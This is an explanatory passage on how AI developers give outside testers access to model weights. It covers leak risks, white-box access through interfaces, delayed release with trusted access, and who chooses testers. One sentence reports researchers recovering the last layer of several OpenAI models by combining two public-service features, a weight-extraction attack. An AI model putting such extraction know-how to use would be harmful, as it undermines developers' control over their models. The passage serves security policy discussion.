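Giving vetted testers copies of the weights is risky, since the LLaMA and Mistral leaks both came after the developer had shared weights with outsiders. De facto white-box access avoids extra copies by having testers work through an interface, but a poorly designed interface could also expose the weights. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of several OpenAI models by combining two features of a public service that each looked harmless, and an auditor's interface has to offer far more access than that service did.

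Z.ai's plan for GLM-5.3 combined trusted access with delayed publication. The delay gave its partners about two weeks to test the model and strengthen their defences. Once the weights were public, the restriction to verified users could control only Z.ai's own service, because anyone could run the model elsewhere and retrain it. Trusted access therefore restricts a dangerous ability only while the weights remain secret.

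Under every restricted arrangement, someone has to decide who counts as a trusted tester. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies offer special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Researchers who study attacks are the most likely to find out how a safeguard fails. An owner who picks the testers can also exclude its harshest critics, which is a reason to let a regulator choose at least some of the testers.
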